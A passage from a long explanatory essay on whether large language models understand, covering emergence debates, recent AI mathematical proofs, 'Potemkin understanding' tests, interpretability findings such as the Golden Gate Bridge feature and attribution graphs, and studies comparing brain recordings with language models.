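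Because language models learn from human writing, some researchers distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage when you squeeze it, a collective effect of its silicon and oxygen atoms that nobody designed. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in a lot of structure from their surroundings. If training adjusts every weight to fit human writing, an impressive answer may come from the writing rather than from any new organisation in the network. In the extreme case, the network would match the regularities in its training text one by one without forming a simpler internal model of anything.

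Language models get much of what they know from their training data. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence that they understand, but not to deny that they do. People also get much of what they know from parents, teachers and books, and Krakauer and colleagues count the brain as a knowledge-in system too. Understanding depends on whether the system turns its input into a smaller number of general connections.

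Krakauer and colleagues also separate capability from intelligence. A pocket calculator is very capable, with efficient methods for many kinds of sums, but it can't detect that two of its methods are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, use the same inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light. Krakauer and colleagues call this reuse "more with less". In 2025, they thought that language models showed emergent capability at best.

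Monkeys and people can learn by trial and error that certain symbols go together in one context but not in another. As they learn, the hippocampus develops a pattern of activity that reflects the context. In a person, a verbal explanation can produce the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown this in a language model. But chatbots can often follow a rule somebody has just explained, so the comparison may be less favourable to people than it seems. To settle it, researchers would have to check whether the explanation reorganises the model's activity in a similar way.

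### Havlík's case for emergence

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík agrees that jumps don't define emergence, but he draws the opposite conclusion about language models. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that emergence depends on the interactions within a network rather than on a comparison with smaller networks. If developers had only ever built very large models, nobody would have seen abilities appear as models grew, yet the models would have the same abilities, with the same causes.

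He compares these abilities to Bedau's weak emergence. We know exactly what each unit does, but he thinks we can only find out what the whole network will be able to do by training it. Small changes can have large effects, as they do in the weather. According to one study he cites, changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can affect the result of training as much as replacing all the starting weights.

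Some people explain emergent abilities away as "in-context learning", or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. A 2023 study of 22 tasks found that without such examples, models did little better than guessing on all but two. Havlík replies that the network's interactions must still turn the examples into an answer. This seems right, since a person who needs an example before she can solve a puzzle still solves it herself.

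But his own standard is too easy to meet, because a network with random weights is unpredictable too. He also argues that we can't, even in principle, deduce a network's ability to generalise from a detailed description of its units. The network that adds by combining angles is a counterexample, because researchers worked out its method by studying its insides. And he assumes that understanding has emerged when he lists "understanding meaning" among the emergent abilities.

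Havlík's disagreement with Krakauer and colleagues is partly about what counts as evidence. He may be right that an ability can be emergent before anyone has found a simpler description of the mechanism behind it. But until someone finds one, we can't tell whether a network has learned a few general connections or many unrelated tricks.

### Proofs that nobody had found before

Language models' most impressive results so far are in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, but Quanta Magazine called the model's disproof innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

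On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, assuming a widely held belief about computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way to encode information, and that it was neither of the codes experts would have expected. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

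In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the computer-checkable version is 17.4 million lines long. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a second conjecture, about whether two kinds of algebraic formula are equally hard to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that their proofs establish different numerical limits, so the result wasn't a fluke of one system.

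The method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes an amount of work that grows as n³. OpenAI also proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that it was 2. A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would presumably have produced the same answer as those colleagues.

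These results rule out the simplest explanations of what models do. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, and there are far too many possibilities for blind trial and error to find one. The system must have some way to distinguish promising steps from hopeless ones. If we judge understanding by the ability to draw inferences and handle new cases, these results are strong evidence of it, at least in mathematics.

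A correct proof from a language model is weaker evidence of its reliability than of its ability. Proof-checking software may have rejected any number of failed attempts first, so we can't infer from the proof how often the model was wrong. Proofs also don't show whether the model's words are about anything in the world, or whether the model experiences anything.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

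Some weaker models failed at much easier tasks. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but supplied a word that didn't rhyme when asked to complete such a poem. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were impressive façades with nothing behind them.

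Exams for people contain only a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if only people who understand the concept answer them all correctly. But if models misunderstand things in ways that people never do, they may pass the same exam without understanding the concept.

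The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, though, it failed about 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain requirements, and about 40% of the time to edit an example as asked. It was also wrong about 27% of the time when it had to say whether something was an example of the concept. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.)

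Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own work. In one test, Claude 3.5 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they would be third cousins. When the researchers showed it the same question and answer again, it didn't agree with the answer. A consistent misunderstanding of cousins wouldn't explain this, because the model would have judged the answer the same way both times.

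The case against understanding has two weaknesses. First, the researchers say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples and didn't give people the same tasks. Some of the tasks also called for judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. Second, under their formal definition, a model that passes the keystone but gets anything else about the concept wrong has only Potemkin understanding. This fits an all-or-nothing notion of understanding, but if understanding comes in degrees, a model that usually recognises a haiku but sometimes fails to write one has some understanding of haikus.

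The results better support a narrower conclusion, that we can infer less from a model's good exam score than from a person's. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the systems that produced the proofs may have very different failure rates.

### The argument from robustness

Mancoridis and colleagues' results fit a more general argument that someone who understands how to solve a problem should still be able to solve it after a trivial change. Language models have often failed after such changes, so critics conclude that their earlier success came from memory or superficial cues. Krakauer and colleagues note that several supposedly emergent abilities later proved less general than they had seemed. Mancoridis and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which would be an odd gap for anything that understood how the two were connected.

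One reply uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. A fluent speaker may lose track of a long sentence because of tiredness or limited memory, but she still knows the grammar. A model might likewise have the right general method but fail to apply it because of an unusual format or a distracting detail.

This reply is convincing only if there is separate evidence of the competence. We credit the tired speaker with knowing the grammar because she gets the sentence right after a rest, or with pencil and paper. Similarly, if a model succeeds when it has room to write out its steps, that supports the claim that it is competent. If it keeps failing whatever help it gets, the claim has no such support. A model could also fail because it contains cruder methods alongside a good one, but only examining its internal workings could confirm that.

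People also fail when a problem changes in trivial ways. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people miss the 7 when asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule. Yet if the rule is that only adults may drink beer, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the child, although the logic is the same. If one failure of this kind showed a complete lack of understanding, the robustness argument would also show that hardly anyone understands "if".

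A more careful version of the argument is based on patterns of failure. People's mistakes on Wason's task are fairly predictable, and most people can see the right answer once someone explains it. A model that keeps giving contradictory answers to the same question, even after an explanation, has a less stable grasp of the subject. This version allows for partial understanding, and its conclusion differs from model to model.

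### Trouble with open-ended research

More recent models have also done poorly at research with no clear target. The research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method that matched one humans had recently found, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

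Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

This is consistent with a proof that contains a completely new construction, because the tasks differ. A mathematical conjecture is an exact statement, and software can check whether a proof of it is correct. Someone doing open-ended research also has to decide which questions are worth asking and when a result is good enough. Both Epoch AI studies cover particular kinds of work that plenty of good mathematicians would also do badly, but they suggest that AI can be very good at finding proofs without being equally good at other kinds of work.

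### Capability without intelligence?

The 2026 proofs are hard to reconcile with Krakauer and colleagues' 2025 comparison of language models to collections of calculators. A calculator applies methods that engineers gave it, whereas OpenAI's system found a code that specialists hadn't thought of. The result on Erdős's conjecture used ideas from a distant field, which looks like the kind of transfer that Krakauer and colleagues said calculators lack.

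They could answer that the proofs show "more with more", since 17.4 million lines is not a compact solution and they had suggested that language models might be especially useful for problems that need brute force. But computer-checkable proofs spell out steps that mathematicians leave out, so their length is a poor measure of how many ideas they contain. A better test is whether people can extract a general idea from the proof.

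The Unique Games proof contains at least one idea that a specialist can explain and others might reuse. The day after its release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs so far. About a month later, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour talk on this one. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, says that she explained the new code, which has a tree-like structure, and how it avoids the problems that had defeated earlier attempts, though she didn't get to one part of the analysis. Finding such an idea in the proof undermines the claim that models have only a stock of separate tricks, but it doesn't meet Krakauer and colleagues' whole standard for intelligence, which includes solving problems quickly and with little energy.

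It is harder to say how well the system itself could explain the idea. Moshkovitz thought the paper was so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help", with irrelevant citations and important claims scattered throughout. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component of the proof was for, it gave a reasonable answer by combining claims from across the paper.

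## Concepts and circuits inside a large language model

Test scores alone can't show what methods a large language model uses, so researchers have tried to interpret its internal workings, as they did with the small networks. They first had to find the right parts to examine.

### More concepts than units

Single units turned out to be the wrong parts to study, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each concept also involves many units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units.

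The activity at one stage of a model is a list of numbers, and we can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in that space. The further the point lies in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more strongly that feature is active.

If all these directions had to be at right angles, 1,000 dimensions would have room for only 1,000 features. Models seem to avoid this limit by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, which researchers call superposition. The idea works even with two units and three features, if the features point 120 degrees apart like the blades of a propeller. Feature A has the coordinates (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a feature, we multiply the units' values by its coordinates and add the results:

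| Features active at strength 1 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, the false readings for B and C are negative, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them. When A and B are both active, each is read at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. This is usually the case in language; a page about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely mentions quantum physics. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have room for vastly more directions that barely interfere with each other.

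To separate the features again, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. Their autoencoder takes the activity x from halfway through the model and tries to rebuild it as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and the total strength of the features. The second penalty pushes the autoencoder to use only a few features at a time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

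The researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random units to test whether features are easier to interpret. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an explanation of when each one was active and used it to predict the activity on new text. Its predictions were better for the features. But the method loses information, since the researchers report only that the rebuilt activity captures at least 65% of the variation in the original. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

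### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. It is the most active feature, on average, when the model processes the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian or Greek. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on the model's activity from text.

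To test whether the feature was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than to bridges or tourist attractions in general, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. When the feature was strongly active, the passages were consistently about the bridge. It was also weakly active for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

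A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's activations are weak. By Anthropic's own ratings, a typical passage that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The post estimates from a graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and compares using that label to calling water "the drowning liquid". One commenter answered that strong activations affect the model's output more. That is a good reason to study them first, but it doesn't explain what the feature does when it is weakly active.

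Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature, holding it fixed at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually replied that it had none. With the feature clamped, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

This intervention is more informative than the correlation with the bridge, because the feature could have tracked mentions of the bridge without affecting anything. The intervention also tested the label on new cases. Researchers had chosen the label from passages where the feature was active, and they then changed the feature in conversations where it wasn't. If the label had been wrong, the model would probably have started talking about something else. However, ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of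 what it usually does.

A feature for computer code that adds numbers is less famous but more relevant to understanding. It is active for the name of a function that adds and for a function that calls another function that adds, but not for one that calls a function that multiplies. The researchers clamped this feature while Claude was working out the result of a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. This led Claude to answer 3 and to give an explanation consistent with that answer, that the program returned the sum of the two numbers.

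### From Dallas to Austin

Explaining how a model gets from a question to an answer requires knowing how its features affect each other, as well as which features it has. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a replacement model with about 30 million features in place of the original units. For one prompt at a time, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and drew the results as an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as lines. They then removed the weak influences and grouped similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they checked it by changing the same features in the original model.

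One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It might have memorised that answer, but the graph showed intermediate steps:

1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that favour naming a capital.
3. Together, these activate features that favour the word "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

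The prompt never mentions Texas, so Haiku must have combined two facts to get the answer this way. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku was also using a shortcut. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found very similar steps in another closed model and in Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A language model produces one token at a time, so Haiku could have improvised the line and chosen a rhyme only at the end, which is roughly what the researchers expected to find.

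Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", three words before "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In another test, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the new lines ended in the corresponding word.

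The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan. But Haiku did choose "like" because of a rhyme it hadn't reached yet, so "it only predicts the next word" is a poor description of it.

### Adding numbers and months

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two sets of features at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

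When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct, but Haiku had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues think that Haiku learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, but better evidence that it can explain why the answer is 95. Similarly, people usually can't say how they remember that 6 + 9 is 15.

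The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. It was active when Haiku had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998. Haiku was using one feature for different kinds of problem, whereas a table of stored answers would need a separate entry for each.

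In 2026, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which later layers convert into February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the result.

These units add with circles, much like the small network for modular addition. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, even for months, which repeat every 12. On the circle that repeats every 5 steps, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but all four have different positions on the circle that repeats every 20 steps.

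### Three tiers of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, sorts findings like these into three tiers. Each tier involves a different kind of connection and requires a different mechanism.

| Tier | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature | The bridge in a Greek text and in a photograph |
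| State of the world | Different things, as they happen to be related | Links between features, which the model may update as things change | Michael Jordan and basketball, or the discs on an Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit that carries out a general procedure | Modular addition |

In the simplest version of the middle tier, a strong weight from a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature stores the bridge's location. Real models store many such facts in overlapping patterns of weights.

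Principled understanding, the top tier, requires more than a general procedure. For example, many models contain a circuit that completes repeated text. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text. One component marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another component finds that mark and copies "Jordan". This works for any sequence, even a random one. But the paper doesn't count it as principled understanding, because the circuit doesn't connect any facts about the world or about numbers.

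The tiers fit the view that understanding is a graded ability to grasp connections, but there is less evidence for the higher tiers. Researchers have found millions of features in large models, while the clearest example of a principle is still in a tiny network that only does addition. The paper also distinguishes between having learned a principle in training and being able to discover a new one when given an unfamiliar problem. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence of that ability to discover principles than any circuit described here.

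### Good and bad methods side by side

Both papers emphasise that a model keeps its crude methods when it acquires better ones. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "sport" activates one group of features that makes sports in general more likely, and the name activates another that makes basketball more likely. The model has also memorised passages word for word, and it uses shortcuts that work only some of the time.

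Merullo and colleagues partly separated these methods by removing the weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

In a language model, a less reliable mechanism sometimes outweighs a better one. Researchers found a circuit that correctly distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether an argument's content is plausible. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that started from the premise that all apples are "vegetations". In another study, researchers raised models' accuracy at balancing brackets from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening the reliable mechanisms.

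A model can also score well using a bad method. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It was reliable, but it based its classifications partly on the actors' names. Replacing an actor with one who usually appeared in reviews of the opposite kind often reversed the result.

Queloz and Beckmann also report a new analysis of the network that predicted taxi journeys in Manhattan and seemed to have a bad map. Together with a colleague, they found an accurate map in the network's activity. On detours and on much longer journeys than those in training, the network marked the taxi's position on the map too weakly, so it sometimes mistook one junction for another. The map was therefore better than the network's errors suggested, but the network was still unreliable on those journeys.

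Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output is controlled by "sound circuitry", roughly meaning mechanisms that preserve the relationships that matter for the task. These mechanisms can vary from case to case and can include crude methods. For example, Haiku gets the right answer to 36 + 59 by combining two ways of estimating it, neither of which would be enough alone.

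This definition helps us decide when to trust a model, but it could make failures too easy to excuse. Whenever a model gets something wrong, its defenders can say that it has a good method but a worse one overrode it. The study of brackets supports that explanation because the errors disappeared when researchers strengthened the good method. Without such an experiment, the explanation is only a guess. For example, we can't tell from GPT-4o's failed ABAB poem alone whether the model had a working method for rhymes that was overridden.

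### Is the feature about the bridge?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that the bridge feature represents the bridge. Any system that predicts text well will probably have internal states that correlate with what the text describes, but a correlation isn't enough to make those states about anything.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from the content, the thing it represents. A vehicle might be a direction in the model's activity, and its content might be the bridge. Researchers often confuse the two when they talk about features. We can know a lot about a vehicle and still be unsure of its content. For example, a state that is active whenever there is a cat might represent cats or anything shaped like a cat.

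*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* answers the sceptic with two requirements from recent philosophical work. The state must help cause the model's behaviour, and the model must use it in a way that explains the model's success. Clamping the bridge feature provides good evidence that it meets the first requirement. It is at least plausible that the feature also meets the second, by helping the model answer questions about the bridge.

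Some philosophers add that something is a representation only if it can be wrong. The paper argues that features can meet this condition because training favours states that do a particular job. If the bridge feature's job is to represent the bridge, applying it to the model itself is a mistake.

But we still need to know what the feature's function is. Pretraining favoured the feature because it helped to predict text about the bridge, so its content might be the bridge itself or writing about the bridge, which nearly always go together in the training text. The feature's response to photographs is some evidence that its content isn't just writing about the bridge, because a photograph of the bridge needn't contain any words. Its weak responses to other San Francisco landmarks raise the same problem. They may be mistakes, or the feature's content may be something vaguer than the bridge,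 and clamping the feature can't show which.

To settle the question, we need a theory of what gives a model's states their content. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, later training that rewards accurate answers could link a feature to the real bridge. Finding more features won't persuade someone who thinks meaning requires perception or an intention to communicate. So these experiments support the claim that a model's states are about the world, but only in combination with a theory that many critics reject.

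### A compact description or a sprawling graph?

Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of emergence to include a simpler description at the higher level. By that standard, the research on Claude looks disappointing, because tens of millions of features are not a small set of variables like pressure and flow. Lindsey and colleagues say that their most consistent finding was complexity, and that the model's mechanisms apparently require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Anthropic estimates that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features with its 2024 methods would take far more computing power than training the model did.

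Researchers do not always find the same mechanism when they repeat a search. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, describes twenty searches of GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could do a task without the rest of the network. The researchers discouraged each search from reusing connections, and they found several sets with little overlap, each good enough to do the task.

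Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems, and the best level depends on what they want to explain. This is a good answer to the worry that a network can be described in several ways, but a weaker answer to the worry that the descriptions are too long, because a description that works for only one prompt doesn't save much effort.

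The published graphs have this weakness. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are among the successes. Even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The replacement model leaves errors that nobody can interpret, and it copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. In one case, a crucial step worked by changing what the model attended to, so the graph did not show it.

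However, some parts of these models have much simpler descriptions than others. The diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin correctly predicted what would happen when researchers replaced Texas with California. The 28 units in Llama handle several kinds of problem with one method. Haiku also reuses features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual were active in all three. When they inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. It also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. This is the kind of compression and reuse that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, though researchers have found it only in the parts they have managed to interpret.

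A complete description of a person's brain would be enormous, so a long description of a system doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. It matters more whether the model relies on a few general connections or on many separate facts and tricks, and the experiments show that it does both. If understanding comes in degrees, a model can therefore have a real grasp of how cities, states and capitals are connected, and a much poorer grasp of another subject that it discusses just as fluently.

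None of these experiments tests for conscious comprehension. As with the patients under anaesthesia, finding information about meaning isn't enough to show experience. The model's own statements aren't much help either. Claude described itself as a bridge after researchers amplified one feature, and its account of how it adds two numbers was false even when they had changed nothing.

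## Comparing brain recordings with language models

Researchers can't take a human brain apart as they do a language model, but they can record its activity while someone listens to a story, run a model on the same story and compare the brain's activity with the model's. Brains and models have very different parts, so finding a similar higher-level organisation in both would support the idea that understanding depends on organisation and could emerge from more than one kind of part.

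### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

The usual tool is an encoding model, a formula that predicts brain activity from a language model's activity. Suppose a woman reads 400 sentences in a brain scanner. For each sentence, researchers have a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from one layer of the language model, and a measurement y from one small region of her brain. They use 360 of the sentences to find the weights that make this formula as accurate as possible:

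y ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

They then apply the formula to the other 40 sentences and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured activity. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the formula is useless.

Even a perfect theory of the brain wouldn't predict the recordings with a correlation of 1, because the measurements are noisy and a person's brain doesn't respond identically when they read the same sentence twice. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation that any predictor could achieve, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's correlation by it. If the ceiling is 0.32, a correlation of 0.16 counts as 50%.

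*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank et al., 2021) tested 43 language models this way on three sets of recordings, two from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and one from electrodes on the surface of the brain. The best model, GPT2-xl, reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on two of the datasets and 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44, but skill at other language tasks made no clear difference. The researchers concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain comprehends language.

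The ceilings were only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, so a model that scores 100% accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the signal, even on the best dataset. GPT2-xl scored about 51% before any training, with random weights. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the design of transformers is already somewhat brain-like, but it could also mean that the test is too easy.

### Signs of prediction in the brain

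Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for prediction more directly. They asked 50 people to guess each word of a podcast transcript from the words before it. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The probability GPT-2 assigned to each word correlated at 0.79 with the share of people who guessed it.

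Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains then listened to the podcast without being asked to guess the next word. The researchers represented each word by a static vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. These vectors predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began the word. When GPT-2's guess was wrong, brain activity before the word reflected that guess rather than the word the speaker said. The researchers concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word.

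They also compared static vectors with GPT-2's, which depend on context. GPT-2 gives "shot" one vector in a sentence about cameras and another in a sentence about whisky. GPT-2's vectors predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, and the static ones at 160.

### Layers in the model and moments in the brain

HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (January 2026) reported that the brain builds up meaning step by step, much as language models do. The article covered *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025), which used the same podcast recordings. The researchers found when each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers best predicted brain activity.

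Deeper layers best matched brain activity at later moments. In Broca's area, a region important for language, the correlation between a layer's number and the time of its best match was 0.85. At the tip of the temporal lobe, the correlation was 0.93, with layer 1 matching best about 100 milliseconds before the word began and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after. A region near the auditory cortex showed no clear order.

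The researchers tested whether the order arises simply because early layers represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the layers between them a mixture. They built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first layer with the last, and the real layers followed the order of brain activity significantly better. Hand-made descriptions of each word's sounds, grammar and meaning didn't reproduce the order at all.

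This is the best evidence here that the brain and the model are organised similarly, because they match across a sequence of steps as well as at one moment. But the model performs the steps in separate layers, while the brain apparently performs them over time in a single region. The researchers suggest that a network with feedback might be a better model of the brain.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the related claim that deeper layers match more advanced brain regions. The study used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. A multilingual model predicted activity in much the same regions for all three languages. However, most of its layers predicted activity about equally well in most regions, even though the layers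 themselves differed. Static vectors often did as well as vectors that reflected context, but the model received only one sentence at a time, which may have limited the benefit of context.

These results don't contradict the podcast study, since the scanner took only one image every two seconds and couldn't detect a sequence lasting half a second. But they suggest that much of the match comes from word meanings, which every layer preserves, rather than from the steps the model uses to process them.

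### An audiobook that seems to predict the next word

The evidence that the brain predicts words before hearing them has a more basic problem. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so an encoding model can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". The brain will then appear to have anticipated "Holmes", even if it was only responding to "Sherlock".

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, using recordings of the brain's magnetic fields from three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They found both supposed signs of prediction. A word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so slightly better for words that were easy to guess.

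The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with two things that can't predict anything, the static vectors of the spoken words and the sound of the audiobook. Both signs appeared again in each case, and also when the researchers repeated the test with the podcast from the 2022 study. In a different set of recordings, which used less natural, computer-generated speech, the advantage for easily guessed words was missing from both the sound and the brain activity.

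The 2022 study tried to rule out this kind of explanation by leaving out word pairs that occurred more than once and removing information about the previous word from each vector. Schönmann and colleagues applied similar corrections to the audiobook, but its sound still seemed to predict upcoming words. The finding about GPT-2's wrong guesses probably has the same weakness, because those guesses also depend on the preceding words. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) also concludes that this kind of result doesn't show that the brain activates words in advance.

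The brain may still make predictions. Schönmann and colleagues point to other evidence that it does, such as reading times that depend on how predictable a word is. In *Language Models*, a commentary on their work, Antonello says that encoding results are only correlations and calls for experiments that test causes.

### How much of the match is about language?

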